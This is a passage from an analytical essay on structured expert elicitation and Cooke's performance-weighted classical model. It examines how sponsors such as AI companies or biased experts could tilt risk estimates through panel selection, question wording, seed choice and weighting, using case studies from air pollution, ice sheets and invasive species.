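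The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) relies much more on conversation. Experts first write down their own judgments, usually starting with the lowest and highest plausible values. A facilitator then leads a discussion, and the group agrees on a single distribution that a rational, impartial observer might hold after listening to them, even if it differs from their personal beliefs.

IDEA stands for investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate. Experts study the question and give private first estimates, typically the lowest plausible value, the highest, and then a best guess. They compare their answers in a facilitated meeting, mainly to make sure they understood the question the same way. Each expert then gives a private second estimate, and an analyst averages these. Some versions give more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers.

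### What each step prevents

**Recruitment.** If anyone with the right qualifications can apply or be nominated, it is harder for the organiser to pick people who will give the desired answer. But the organiser still decides which qualifications count, and open recruitment is difficult in practice. Baret and colleagues wanted a larger and more varied group of computer scientists, but of the roughly 170 people they selected, 119 had been recommended by their existing experts. Recommendations are a practical way to find specialists, but the resulting panel may share the opinions of its first members. *Opening the research agenda for selection of hot spots for human biomonitoring* describes a Belgian project that planned to have outside experts assess possible research sites. The project's own natural scientists wanted to assess the public health and research aspects themselves, arguing that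 they had the expertise and that it would be simpler. After intense debate, they were allowed to do so.

**Disclosure of interests.** Disclosure lets readers check whether people with a stake gave different answers from people without one. It doesn't remove the stake, and with only ten experts, readers can rarely detect a difference unless it is very large. The NRC advises documenting possible conflicts but does not automatically exclude people who have them. Excluding everyone with a conflict would be difficult in a small field. One member of the original SSHAC committee, for instance, is a hazard consultant who also co-wrote the 2018 guidelines.

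**Private first estimates** stop experts from anchoring on the first number someone says aloud. They also create a record of what each person thought before hearing from colleagues or the sponsor, which would make it visible if the whole group later moved towards the sponsor's preferred answer. They don't remove the bias of an expert who arrives with a preferred answer.

**Bounds before the best guess.** Giving the bounds first makes an expert less likely to put too narrow a range around a favourite number. An expert who wants a low answer can still give low values for both bounds.

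**Written reasons.** An expert who has to explain a number can't easily choose one that has no support. But when the evidence supports anything from 30% to 96%, an expert can write a good explanation for almost any value. Written records can also make experts less willing to change their minds, so the NRC recommends that teams not describe their preliminary models in detail in the final report. This is a sensible protection against anchoring, but it makes it harder for outsiders to see which numbers changed after the team saw its first results. A sealed copy of the early model, which reviewers could open later, would probably solve both problems.

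**Facilitated discussion.** A meeting of all 16 people in Anthropic's survey could have cleared up misreadings of the threshold in both directions. But a facilitator might press only the people with inconvenient estimates, so the protocol should require the facilitator to question the highest and lowest answers equally. Discussion may also lead people to conform, but it need not make them overconfident. *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, a study of threats to bays in New Zealand, found that experts who worked in groups agreed more with one another and were less certain.

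**Private revision.** Experts can change their answers in private without losing face, or decline to follow the group, but they may not bother to revise at all. Baret and colleagues invited their experts to revise their survey answers after a three-hour meeting, and none did, although several had said during the meeting that they would now answer differently. The project team therefore had to supplement the survey results with its own reading of the discussion. This is a serious problem if the organiser has a stake in the result, because the organiser ends up deciding what the experts meant. Collecting the second estimates before the meeting ends would be a simple fix.

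**Mechanical aggregation.** A fixed formula prevents the analyst from giving more weight to convenient answers, but it has to be chosen before the analyst sees them. Aspinall (2013), in *Expert Elicitation*, describes the principle as agreeing on the method without knowing what result it will give. Suppose four experts put a probability at 1%, 2%, 5% and 20%. The ordinary average is 7%, the geometric mean is about 3.8% and the median is 3.5%. Each method has respectable defenders, so an analyst who chose after seeing the answers could halve the estimate and still cite support for the choice. SHELF doesn't use a formula, so it depends more on the facilitator.

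Few of these steps have been tested thoroughly, even as protections against ordinary error. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, which combined a review of methods with controlled experiments, found that recommendations on almost every choice of method lacked empirical evidence. The case for most of these steps rests on what is known about judgment in general and on the record they leave.

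### Twelve experts on air pollution

In 2006 the US Environmental Protection Agency published an elicitation it had commissioned on fine particles, tiny airborne particles that come from burning fuel and other sources. The agency wanted to know how much the death rate among American adults would fall if the average concentration of these particles fell by one microgram per cubic metre. Avoided deaths made up most of the monetary benefits in its analyses of air pollution rules, so a higher estimate would make strict rules easier to justify. This gave the agency a possible motive to overstate the risk.

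The agency's contractors chose twelve experts from nominations by other scientists and interviewed each one separately. The experts gave probability distributions for the effect and explained them. Together, their answers suggested that the effect could be larger and more uncertain than the agency had been assuming. The agency had reason to welcome the larger effect but not particularly the added uncertainty, so the result is mild evidence that the procedure was not simply producing what its sponsor wanted.

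The experts differed even on whether the particles cause deaths. Ten of them put the probability of a causal link at 90% or more, while the other two put it at 70% and 35%. If the ten had all said 95%, the panel's average would have been 88%, but a panel of four that included the two less confident experts would have averaged 74%. The choice of panel could therefore have changed the result substantially, and an organiser who knew the experts' published views could have predicted in which direction.

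Experts could include their doubts about causation in their distributions, or they could give a distribution that assumed a causal link and state the probability of the link separately. Suppose an expert gives causation a 35% chance and thinks deaths would fall by 1% if the link is real. The expected fall is 0.35%, so someone who used the 1% without the condition would overstate this expert's estimate almost threefold. Models of loss of control have many conditional probabilities, so the same mistake would be easy to make there, whether by accident or because someone wanted the larger number.

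*Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* describes a smaller elicitation on two flame retardants. The experts thought that misunderstandings of the questionnaire might have influenced their answers, and they disagreed about what counted as a policy action. They also wanted to be able to answer "I don't know", since the form offered only "very low confidence". An analyst will average a number given with very low confidence with the rest, whereas an expert who declines to give a number reveals that the panel may lack the knowledge to answer.

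### When elicitation is worth doing

Granger Morgan, an engineer who has run many elicitations, raises this last problem in *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* (2014). He argues that on some topics no expert, however distinguished, knows enough to make informed predictions. An elicitation protocol will still produce a distribution on such a topic. Morgan also warns about overconfidence and about relying only on words such as "likely", and he advises testing and refining a protocol repeatedly before using it.

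Morgan mainly warns against treating elicitation as a substitute for research. He says that it is neither cheap nor easy, and that people should use it only when a decision cannot wait and the best available research still leaves too much unknown. For an AI company, this means that a panel's estimate of uplift should not replace a feasible experiment. The company would be most tempted to make that substitution if it expected an unwelcome result from the experiment.

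The time and money required vary widely. At the high end, one Level 3 earthquake study, *Central and Eastern United States seismic source characterization for nuclear facilities*, ran from April 2008 to December 2011. A National Academies panel thought that the most elaborate form of the SSHAC procedure would almost certainly be used only for major critical facilities. At the low end, Baret and colleagues offered some computer scientists €800 each to complete a survey. At that rate, having nine specialists answer for each of SaferAI's nine cyber scenarios would cost about €65,000 in fees, not counting recruitment, facilitation and analysis. That is very little for a leading AI company but a lot for a small research group, so a rule requiring full structured elicitation from everyone could leave only companies able to produce estimates that qualify.

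Time is the harder constraint, because an AI system may be out of date long before a three-year study of it is finished. A shorter protocol can fit into a release schedule, but it gives reviewers less time to object. A company could also use the schedule to justify skipping the steps most likely to cause trouble.

### Who writes the questions

Structured elicitation makes some kinds of tuning much harder. Suppose eight experts each estimate a probability at 10%, and their answers are averaged with equal weights. If the sponsor persuades one of them to say 5%, the average falls only to about 9.4%. To halve it, the sponsor would have to persuade all eight to do the same, with their earlier estimates on record and reviewers watching.

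Changing the question is much easier. SaferAI asked its specialists to assume that attackers had full access to the AI system. A company could ask the same people to assume that its safeguards were working. If this halved every answer, the average would fall to 5%, even though every expert answered sincerely. Both questions are reasonable, but the second produces a lower estimate partly because it assumes what the company needs to show.

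Under the SSHAC guidelines, the sponsor is often the company that will use the study to apply for a licence. It pays for the work, owns the results and specifies what the study must deliver. It appoints the project manager, who helps to appoint the technical leaders, and it may suggest candidates to chair the review panel. Once the work has begun, the sponsor is not supposed to intervene except to change the schedule or the deliverables or to answer questions. The guidelines thus restrict the sponsor most after many of the important choices have been made. The regulator can offset some of the sponsor's influence, because it should have a say in the level of the study, can attend the workshops and can reject the result.

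Experts can also help set the questions. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* recommends elicitation for a model's boundaries, structure and assumptions as well as its parameters. The European Food Safety Authority's 2014 guidance instead divides the work among three groups. One defines the problem, another chooses the experts and the protocol, and the third runs the elicitation. Someone who wants a particular answer then has to influence several groups, although all of them may still report to the same organisation.

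The funding of the SSHAC committee suggests a stronger check. The regulator and the industry had each sponsored a study, with conflicting results, and then jointly funded the procedure that both would use. If sponsors with opposing interests have to agree on the wording of a question before anyone answers it, neither can easily word it in its own favour. They can still agree on a question that suits them both. The committee's sponsors disagreed about earthquakes, but none of them opposed nuclear power.

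## Weighting experts by their record

With equal weights, an expert whose ranges usually miss the truth has as much influence as one whose ranges usually contain it. Under performance weighting, experts answer seed questions along with the target questions, and those who do better on the seed questions get more weight on the target questions. The analyst already knows the true answers to the seed questions or will soon learn them.

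The best-known version is the classical model, which Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, proposed with two colleagues in 1988. It is named after classical hypothesis testing because the analyst treats each expert's probabilities as a hypothesis and checks how well the true answers fit it. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) gives the formulas and much practical advice.

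### The calibration score

For each question, the expert gives 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles. An expert who answers 10, 40 and 90 attacks a year thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is 10 or lower, an even chance that it is 40 or lower, and a 95% chance that it is 90 or lower. The percentiles divide the possible values into four bins. If the expert's probabilities are right, true answers should fall into the bins at rates of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05, so the expected counts for 20 seed questions are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

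Let N be the number of seed questions, p₁ to p₄ the expected rates, and s₁ to s₄ the shares of true answers that actually fell into each bin. The analyst calculates

2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

An empty bin adds nothing to the statistic, which is zero when the shares match the expected rates and grows as they differ more from those rates. For a perfectly calibrated expert answering many independent questions, the statistic follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom (three because the four shares must add up to one). The calibration score is the p-value, the probability that such an expert would get a statistic at least this large.

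| Expert | Below 5th percentile | 5th to 50th | 50th to 95th | Above 95th | Statistic | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Overconfident | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20.4 | 0.00014 |
| Guesses too low | 0 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 17.1 | 0.0007 |

The overconfident expert's shares are all 0.25. Each outer bin adds 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.05), or about 0.40, and each inner bin adds 0.25 × ln(0.25/0.45), or about −0.15. The four add up to 0.51, and multiplying by 2N = 40 gives 20.4. This expert's ranges should have missed the truth twice in 20 questions but missed it ten times. The third expert's ranges missed six times, always because the truth was higher. An expert who guessed too high, with counts of 6, 10, 4 and 0, would get the same score, so the formula doesn't distinguish understatement from overstatement.

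The score is much less sensitive to a small, consistent bias. Suppose an expert's ranges have the right width, but every estimate is too low by half the typical error. In the earlier example, a shift of that size in nine parameters lowered the modelled risk by a factor of 23. Out of 20 true answers, about 6 would fall in the second bin, 11 in the third and 3 in the fourth, which gives a score of about 0.10. One perfectly calibrated expert in ten would do that badly by chance, so twenty questions can't reliably detect a bias this small.

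Most studies use even fewer seed questions. Hanea and Nane point out that 20 is the smallest number on which anyone can score 1. With ten, the most common number, the best possible score is 0.83, and the statistic doesn't follow the chi-squared distribution closely. In their example, two experts gave identical 90% ranges on all ten questions, but one scored 0.83 and the other 0.39. The scores differed only because four of the second expert's medians matched the true answers exactly, and the formula counts an exact match as falling in the lower bin. Hanea and Nane advise against reading much into differences between high scores, and recommend at least 15 seed questions when a workshop lasts at least a day and has at most 35 target questions.

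### Information, weights and the cut-off

An expert could stay well calibrated by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The information score therefore rewards concentrated answers. For each question, the analyst finds the smallest interval that contains every expert's percentiles and the true answer if it is known, then usually extends it by 10% at each end. Let r₁ to r₄ be the shares of this extended interval that an expert's four bins take up. The information score for the question is

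0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

and the expert's overall score is the average over the seed questions. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.15. Halving the range has roughly doubled the score. But an expert who answers 15, 17 and 75 also scores 1.15, because nearly half of the probability is packed between 15 and 17.

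The score depends on the rest of the panel, because one colleague's extreme answer stretches the interval and makes everyone else look more informative. It also depends on whether the analyst measures the interval on an ordinary or a logarithmic scale. Hanea and Nane suggest a logarithmic scale when answers span more than about four orders of magnitude, and say that this rule is based on experience rather than theory.

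An expert's weight, before the analyst rescales the weights to add up to one, is

calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at least α, and zero otherwise

Suppose the three experts in the table have information scores of 1, 2 and 1.5. Multiplying these by their calibration scores gives 1, 0.00028 and 0.001, so the well-calibrated expert gets 99.9% of the weight even without a cut-off. The overconfident expert would have to be about 7,000 times as informative as the well-calibrated one to get the same weight, but real experts in the same study typically differ by a factor of about three. Calibration therefore determines which experts get substantial weight, and information mostly affects the weights of experts who are about equally well calibrated.

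The cut-off, α, makes the weight a proper scoring rule, meaning that experts expect the best score when they report what they believe. This guarantee holds only over a long run of questions and for experts who care about their weight. The theory requires a cut-off but does not fix its level, so the analyst tries each expert's calibration score as the cut-off, combines the experts who remain, and scores the combination on the seed questions as if it were another expert. The analyst then keeps the cut-off that gives the highest product of calibration and information. In *TU Delft expert judgment data base*, Cooke and Goossens (2008) explain that they don't just search for the best-scoring set of weights because, on real data, such weights often bear little relation to how well each expert did and could encourage experts to distort their answers.

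The analyst then averages the experts' whole distributions using these weights to get the final answer. Averaging their percentiles instead, a common shortcut, can produce a range that the experts consider very unlikely. For example, if one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the percentiles gives a range of 5 to 6. A variant called item weighting uses an expert's information score on each question separately, so that experts who give a wide range on an unfamiliar question lose influence on that question only.

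### Who chooses the seeds

Good seed questions resemble the target questions closely enough that success on one suggests success on the other. Hanea and Nane rank predictions above questions about the past, because nobody can look up the answer, and questions from the same subject above questions from a neighbouring one. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, advise against general-knowledge questions such as the population of Venice, since experts do no better than other people on them and their scores don't predict how they do in their own field.

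People can tweak the result by choosing different seed questions, although Cooke and Goossens write that it is "impossible to tweak these measures for extra-scientific expediency". Their claim is mostly true of the formulas once everyone has agreed to them and the experts have answered. In a study of Dutch office rents in the same paper, three portfolio managers and two risk analysts answered 16 seed questions about rent indices, and one portfolio manager received all the weight. Cooke and Goossens then removed the seed questions one at a time and recalculated. For eight of the 16, leaving out that question changed the combined distribution about as much as the experts differed from their own average. Removing another portfolio manager, whose weight was zero, also changed the distribution.

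None of this suggests that anyone chose the rent questions for their effect. But an organiser who knew the experts' opinions and strengths could favour some experts by choosing seeds they were likely to answer well. The organiser would have to do this before seeing the answers, which makes it harder than picking a panel whose published views are known. Dropping a seed afterwards as "badly worded" would be easier than choosing seeds this way, so a protocol should fix the grounds for dropping one in advance.

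### How experts and combinations have scored

Cooke and Goossens collected 45 expert panels from the method's first 17 years or so, on subjects from nuclear accidents to volcanoes. In 27 of them, the combination with performance weights had a higher product of calibration and information than both the equal-weight combination and the best single expert. In another 15, the best expert received all the weight, so the combination was the same as that expert. Equal weighting scored highest only once, in a panel on ammonia. In a panel on how radioactive material moves through soil, every expert and every combination was very poorly calibrated, with scores of about 0.0001. Cooke and Goossens re-examined the questions, found no satisfactory explanation, and attributed the result to the small number of experts and bad luck.

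*Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) added 33 studies completed between 2006 and March 2015, each with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seed questions. Although all 320 experts were established specialists, Colson and Cooke's 2018 review of the same studies reports that only 87 scored above 0.05, the conventional limit below which statisticians reject a hypothesis, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Most studies still had at least one expert above 0.05.

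Equal-weight combinations did far better than most of the experts in them. Their calibration scores were below 0.05 in only one of the 33 studies, because experts' errors partly cancel and averaging their distributions widens the range. The strongest argument for performance weighting is therefore that equal weighting often gives very wide ranges, not that it gives wrong answers. Performance weighting had the higher product of calibration and information in 32 of the 33 studies.

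### Clemen's objection

All these comparisons scored the combinations on the same seed questions that the analysts had used to set the weights. A method that chooses its weights to do well on certain questions should do well on those questions. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen raised this problem. Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, asked how the method does out of sample, on questions that played no part in setting the weights. (He also asked whether it gives experts a reason to report their beliefs honestly.)

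The ideal test would be to wait for the answers to the target questions. This is rarely possible, since people mostly use expert elicitation when the answers won't be available in time. In the office-rent study, though, the firm learned the actual rents a year later. When Cooke and Goossens counted these 15 answers as extra seeds, performance weighting had a calibration score of 0.82 over all 31 questions and equal weighting had 0.005. But the new answers could then also affect the weights, so this is not a clean test either.

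Clemen instead removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the others, and checked the resulting prediction for the removed question. Colson and Cooke report that performance weighting did better than equal weighting in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, performance weighting would win nine or more about 21% of the time.

Cooke (2008) agreed that this was the most important issue Clemen had raised, but argued that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weighting. Colson and Cooke illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%. After equal numbers of heads and tails, their records are equally good, so performance weighting gives each half the weight and correctly puts the chance of heads at 50%. Removing one tail makes the first expert's record look four times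 as good as the second's, so the combination puts the chance of heads at 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20%, or 68%, and the chance of the missing tail at only 32%. Removing a head does the same in reverse. Over ten tosses, this makes performance weighting look about 90 times worse than it is.

This reply is right about the test, but the example also suggests that the weights in a small study are unstable, even if performance weighting is better on average. If leaving out one question can quadruple one expert's influence relative to another's, so can including one.

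Other researchers got mixed results. Lin and Cheng repeated the one-at-a-time test and found a significant advantage for performance weighting across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40. Colson and Cooke found large differences between Lin and Cheng's scores and those from the standard software. Cooke took 13 panels with at least 16 seed questions each, split each panel's questions in half, and used each half to predict the other. Performance weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons.

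Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani (2014), in *The effect of the number of seed variables*, tested this much more thoroughly. They split each study's seed questions in every possible way into a training set, which determined the weights, and a test set. A study with ten seeds has 1,022 such splits. Performance weighting did better in 45 of 62 studies, and its median was closer to the true answer in 74% of about 75 million predictions. Later checks found some coding errors, but they affected only a few cases.

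### The 33 studies out of sample

Colson and Cooke applied the corrected code to their 33 studies, using only the splits that put 80% of the seed questions in the training set. A study with ten seed questions gave 45 splits, each with eight questions for setting the weights and two for scoring both combinations. They then averaged the scores over the splits. Performance weighting did better in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. In a typical study, its score was 3.36 times that of equal weighting when the same questions served for both training and testing. The ratio fell to 1.44 on questions held out of training, so more than half of the apparent advantage had come from testing on the training questions.

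Cooke invented the method, so he has a stake in whether it works, and his choices deserve the same scrutiny as a company's. The 80% split is the most obvious one to check:

| Share of seeds in the training set | Studies in which performance weighting did better (of 33) |
|---|---|
| 10% | 22 |
| 20% | 19 |
| 30% | 20 |
| 40% | 20 |
| 50% | 22 |
| 60% | 24 |
| 70% | 26 |
| 80% | 26 |
| 90% | 25 |

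The 80% split tied for the best result, but there were good reasons for choosing it that did not depend on the result. Weights vary widely when the training set is small, and a large training set gives weights similar to those the study would actually use. Colson and Cooke also published results for every training-set size. Performance weighting was ahead at all of them, though its lead at 20% could easily be chance. They made the data public too, and so did about as much as anyone can ask of a researcher testing his own method.

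At the 80% split, performance weighting gave narrower ranges than equal weighting but was less well calibrated out of sample. Its calibration score was about three-quarters that of equal weighting, while its information score was about twice as high, which corresponds to a 90% range about half as wide. Performance weighting had the higher combined score because the formula multiplies the two. On this evidence, someone who cared only about calibration would choose equal weighting.

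Narrower ranges can sharply lower a model's 95th percentile, as in the earlier nine-parameter example, but here they may be justified because they come from experts with better records. The analyst should still choose the weighting before seeing the target answers, but can base the choice on the seed questions. For example, Colson and Cooke suggest that an analyst might use equal weights if performance weights do worse out of sample in that study.

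Results varied a lot between studies. In a study of flight crew errors, performance weights scored about seven times as high as equal weights. In a study of the effectiveness of surgical procedures in San Diego, they scored less than half as high, although they had looked better in the ordinary comparison. Neither the number of experts nor the number of seeds predicted how well performance weighting would do, but the calibration of the best expert did. The method therefore seems to work mainly by finding one or two good experts, and to help little when a panel has none.

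### Skill or luck

Performance weighting assumes that differences between experts' scores reflect more than luck, but luck can change the calibration score a lot. With many seed questions, a perfectly calibrated expert is equally likely to get any score between 0 and 1. If two such experts are equally informative, one will get at least three times the other's weight about a third of the time, and at least ten times the other's weight about a tenth of the time.

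Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, tested whether luck could explain the differences between experts' scores in 49 studies, including the earlier 33. For each study, they created 1,000 artificial panels by shuffling the experts' answers to each question among the panel's members. If the experts don't really differ in skill, shuffling shouldn't change how the scores are distributed. The real panel's average calibration score was above the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels' averages in 20 of the 49 studies, when chance would produce two or three. Shuffling breaks up the records of consistently good and consistently bad experts, and both kinds evidently existed. Cooke and colleagues estimate that in about a fifth of the studies, the experts may not have really differed in skill.

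They also repeated the out-of-sample test, and performance weighting did better in 42 of the 49 studies. If the results for the original 33 stayed the same, it did better in all 16 new ones. Neither test directly measures whether skill on seed questions carries over to target questions, which is the most important question. An expert may be consistently good at predicting next year's fish catch but no better than anyone else at estimating what the catch would have been under different circumstances.

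### Point forecasts

When people want a single best estimate instead of a range, they usually ask each expert for one number and take the average. Cooke and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives on 570 seed questions whose answers they knew, using each expert's median as that expert's best estimate.

The first alternative averaged the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and took the median of the result. The typical error of the simple average was 1.46 times as large as the error of this method, which is a 32% reduction. The second alternative did the same with performance weights, and the simple average's error was 1.65 times as large. This is a 39% reduction (1 − 1/1.65), although Cooke and colleagues describe it as 65%.

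Most of the improvement therefore came from asking for ranges and combining them properly, which requires no seed questions. Performance weights reduced the remaining error by only about 12%. That figure is probably too high, because Cooke and colleagues appear to have tested the weights on the same questions they used to set them.

One of the questions shows how averaging single numbers can go wrong. Forty-eight experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200, but the average of the experts' medians was 533 because a few very high answers pulled it up. The medians of both combined distributions were close to 200. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, argues that such extreme answers are common enough that adding experts can make an average of point forecasts worse. Combining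 distributions avoids this, and larger panels then help. Averaging estimates of how many groups would misuse an AI system could easily go wrong in the same way, since plausible answers span several orders of magnitude.

### Whether weighting is worth the trouble

In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment: Do Good Things Come to Those Who Weight?*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) raised a more general doubt about whether weighting experts is worthwhile. The first reason for doubt is the work involved. Someone has to find questions that resemble the targets, have definite answers, and are not already familiar to the experts. This takes a good knowledge of the subject, so Hanea and Nane recommend bringing in one or two specialists to help. Those specialists then can't serve on the panel, and a small field may not be able to spare them. Cooke and colleagues think it is even harder to find analysts who understand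 the method well enough to explain it to the experts and the people paying for the study.

The scores also measure only part of what makes someone an expert. A person may understand a problem better than anyone else and still give ranges that are too narrow. Giving that person a weight of zero seems wasteful and can look insulting. Defenders reply that an expert with zero weight still contributes, because everyone's answers help set the interval that the information score depends on. They add that an expert often drops out because others with better scores have already covered the same ground. This may not satisfy a sponsor who has paid for ten experts and finds that the result depends on one. The result depended on a single expert in about a third of the early studies and nearly half of the later ones.

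Training could be an easier remedy for overconfidence than weighting. Experts who practise on questions with known answers may learn to widen their ranges, and the panel could then use equal weights without producing such wide results. An analyst could also do both.

Weighting experts by reputation works badly, although it would avoid the need for seed questions. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review describes research on six panels in which experts rated one another. The ratings matched years of experience and publication records but not performance. Weights based on how often other scientists cited an expert could produce combined estimates with unacceptably low calibration. A sponsor can also manipulate reputation more easily, since it can honestly describe almost any senior person it prefers as distinguished.

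On balance, the evidence supports performance weighting when good seed questions exist and decision-makers need narrower ranges than equal weighting provides. It does not show that equal weighting is a serious mistake. With ten or fewer seed questions, or with questions from a neighbouring field, equal weighting may well be the better choice, because the narrower ranges would be based on very little relevant evidence.

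### Foodborne disease

The World Health Organization used the classical model between 2011 and 2013 to estimate how much of the harm from certain diseases and contaminants comes through food. Records often show that people fell ill but not whether they caught the illness from food, water or contact with animals. The study had 72 experts spread over 134 panels, so many of them must have served on several. Colson and Cooke left the study out of their validation because the results of overlapping panels are not independent. The overlap also means that one heavily weighted expert's bias can push many of the estimates in the same direction.

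Two smaller studies of campylobacter, a common cause of food poisoning, show how weighting can affect a single panel's results. In the Netherlands, 12 experts answered ten seed questions, and one received all the weight. This raised the calibration score from 0.47 to 0.83 and the information score from 0.20 to 1.48. By the formula above, that rise in information means the ranges were roughly a quarter as wide. In Greece, six experts answered ten seed questions, and one again received all the weight. The information score rose from 0.34 to 0.86, but calibration fell slightly, from 0.55 to 0.49. The Greek result is closer to Colson and Cooke's later out-of-sample findings.

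### Ice sheets and the Great Lakes

Scientists have twice used the model to estimate how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Physical models of ice sheets leave out important processes or represent them inconsistently, and coastal planners need to know about unlikely high outcomes as well as the most likely one.

In the 2012 study, ten experts answered 11 seed questions. Equal weighting scored 0.49 for calibration and 0.52 for information. Performance weighting gave all the weight to one expert and scored 0.40 and 1.55, so its ranges on the seed questions were roughly a third as wide. With item weights, two experts shared the influence, and the scores were 0.62 and 1.04. But when Colson and Cooke tested performance weighting out of sample, its score was only 0.88 times that of equal weighting. A planner who set the height of a sea wall using the narrower range would have relied on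 a gain in precision that did not hold up in that test.

The 2018 study was larger, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, but the weights were unstable. Cooke and colleagues recalculated them for all 560 ways of choosing 13 of the seeds. Eight experts received weight at least once, and seven of those eight had no influence in some cases and all of it in others. The cross-validation therefore supports the method in general, as Cooke and colleagues say, but not the particular weights that one study produces.

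A study of invasive species in the Great Lakes comes closer than either of these studies to showing directly how the choice of weights changes a decision. Ships entering through the St. Lawrence Seaway have brought in species that damage fisheries and clog water pipes. To estimate the cost, Rothlisberger and colleagues had to compare the lakes as they are with lakes that such ships had never reached. According to the 2018 review, nine experts answered 13 seed questions, on matters such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, and 41 target questions.

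The experts' calibration scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. Equal weighting scored 0.044, just below the conventional limit, while performance weighting scored 0.93 and used only two of the nine experts. The two methods performed almost equally well out of sample. The choice of method made little difference to the median damage estimates, but equal weighting made the 90% ranges 34% wider on average.

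Using performance weights, Rothlisberger and colleagues put the annual loss at $138 million, including $106 million for sport fishing. They estimated that preventing further invasions would save a little over $1.45 billion over 50 years, while keeping the seaway open to ocean-going ships would save $1.41 billion in transport costs. Lowering the estimated savings from prevention by about 3% would reverse the comparison.

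The choice between the median and the average probably mattered more here than the weights. The $106 million is a median, and the experts saw a 5% chance that the loss to sport fishing exceeded $800 million a year. If their combined distribution was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, the average loss would be about $225 million. Cost-benefit analysts normally use averages, so someone who wanted to close the seaway could have cited the higher figure, while an opponent could have cited the median from the same experts and weights.

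## Whether scoring restrains an expert with a motive

Cooke's method gives more weight to experts who judge uncertainty well on the seed questions. This might also restrain experts who want a particular answer, if they treat the target questions as they treat the seeds. Those who distort their answers to both would score badly on the seeds and get less weight, so the result would move towards skilled experts who answered the targets honestly.

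The claim that seeds reward honesty is mostly right. However, a proper scoring rule suits people who want the highest expected score, and an expert gains influence by scoring better than colleagues. Witkowski et al. (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, describe a model in which forecasters who compete for rank typically report more extreme probabilities than they believe. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (2024) shows that the best forecaster can have the opposite incentive, to report more moderate probabilities, however many events the contest covers. Both results are plausible, because a forecaster who is behind needs a lucky gamble to win, while the leader wants to avoid risk. But these distortions are probably small compared with the main incentive, which is to answer the seeds well. The claim that experts treat the targets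 the same way is weaker.

### Honest on the seeds, shaded on the targets

Suppose five experts all believe that a step in an attack has a 10% chance of succeeding. Four say so, but the fifth, whose employer would like a lower figure, reports 1%. With equal weights, the panel's answer is (4 × 10% + 1%) / 5, or 8.2%. If the fifth expert has earned a weight of 0.7 by answering the seed questions honestly and well, the answer is 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 10%, or 3.7%. The median of the five answers is 10% in both cases. A weight of 0.7 is not extreme, because one expert received all the weight in about a third of the early studies.

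Nothing in the fifth expert's record would reveal the problem, because the analyst calculates calibration only from the seed questions. He also has more reason than his colleagues to do well on those questions, since a good score gives him more influence over the answers he cares about.

The effect grows if he shades several parameters. Suppose a model multiplies nine parameters, and he either halves or doubles his estimate of every one while his colleagues report what all five believe. (Doubling assumes parameters with room to double, such as numbers of attackers.) The average result then changes as follows:

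| How the analyst combines the answers | He halves all nine | He doubles all nine |
|---|---|---|
| Averages each parameter, equal weights | Falls by a factor of 2.6 | Rises by a factor of 5 |
| Averages each parameter, his weight 0.7 | Falls by a factor of 48 | Rises by a factor of 119 |
| Takes each simulation run from one expert, equal weights | Falls by a factor of 1.25 | Rises by a factor of 103 |
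| Takes each simulation run from one expert, his weight 0.7 | Falls by a factor of 3.3 | Rises by a factor of 359 |

SaferAI uses one expert's estimates for each run. This limits how far an expert can lower the average by understating risk, because the runs that use other experts' estimates are unaffected. It protects much less against overstatement, because a minority of enormous results can dominate the average.

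With item weights, an expert with a motive can also gain influence over a target question by narrowing his range for it. Suppose two experts have the same calibration score and equally informative answers, so each has half the weight. If one narrows his range enough to double his information score, he gets two-thirds of the weight on that question. Nobody can show that his range was too narrow, because the true answer isn't known.

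### Whether behaviour carries over

According to Hanea and Nane, one of the main assumptions of the classical model is that performance on the seed questions predicts performance on the target questions. But they see no reason to expect skill at one type of task to transfer to another, and they cite two studies in which greater skill at giving percentiles was associated with less skill at judging how quantities depend on one another.

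Nane and Hanea (2021) raised the same doubt when they interviewed Cooke in *Building on Foundations*. He asked in reply whether you would give two experts equal weight on the targets if one was accurate and informative on the seeds and the other was hugely overconfident. Most people would not. But his question is about skill, and it is harder to answer if the accurate expert's employer has a stake in the targets and none in the seeds.

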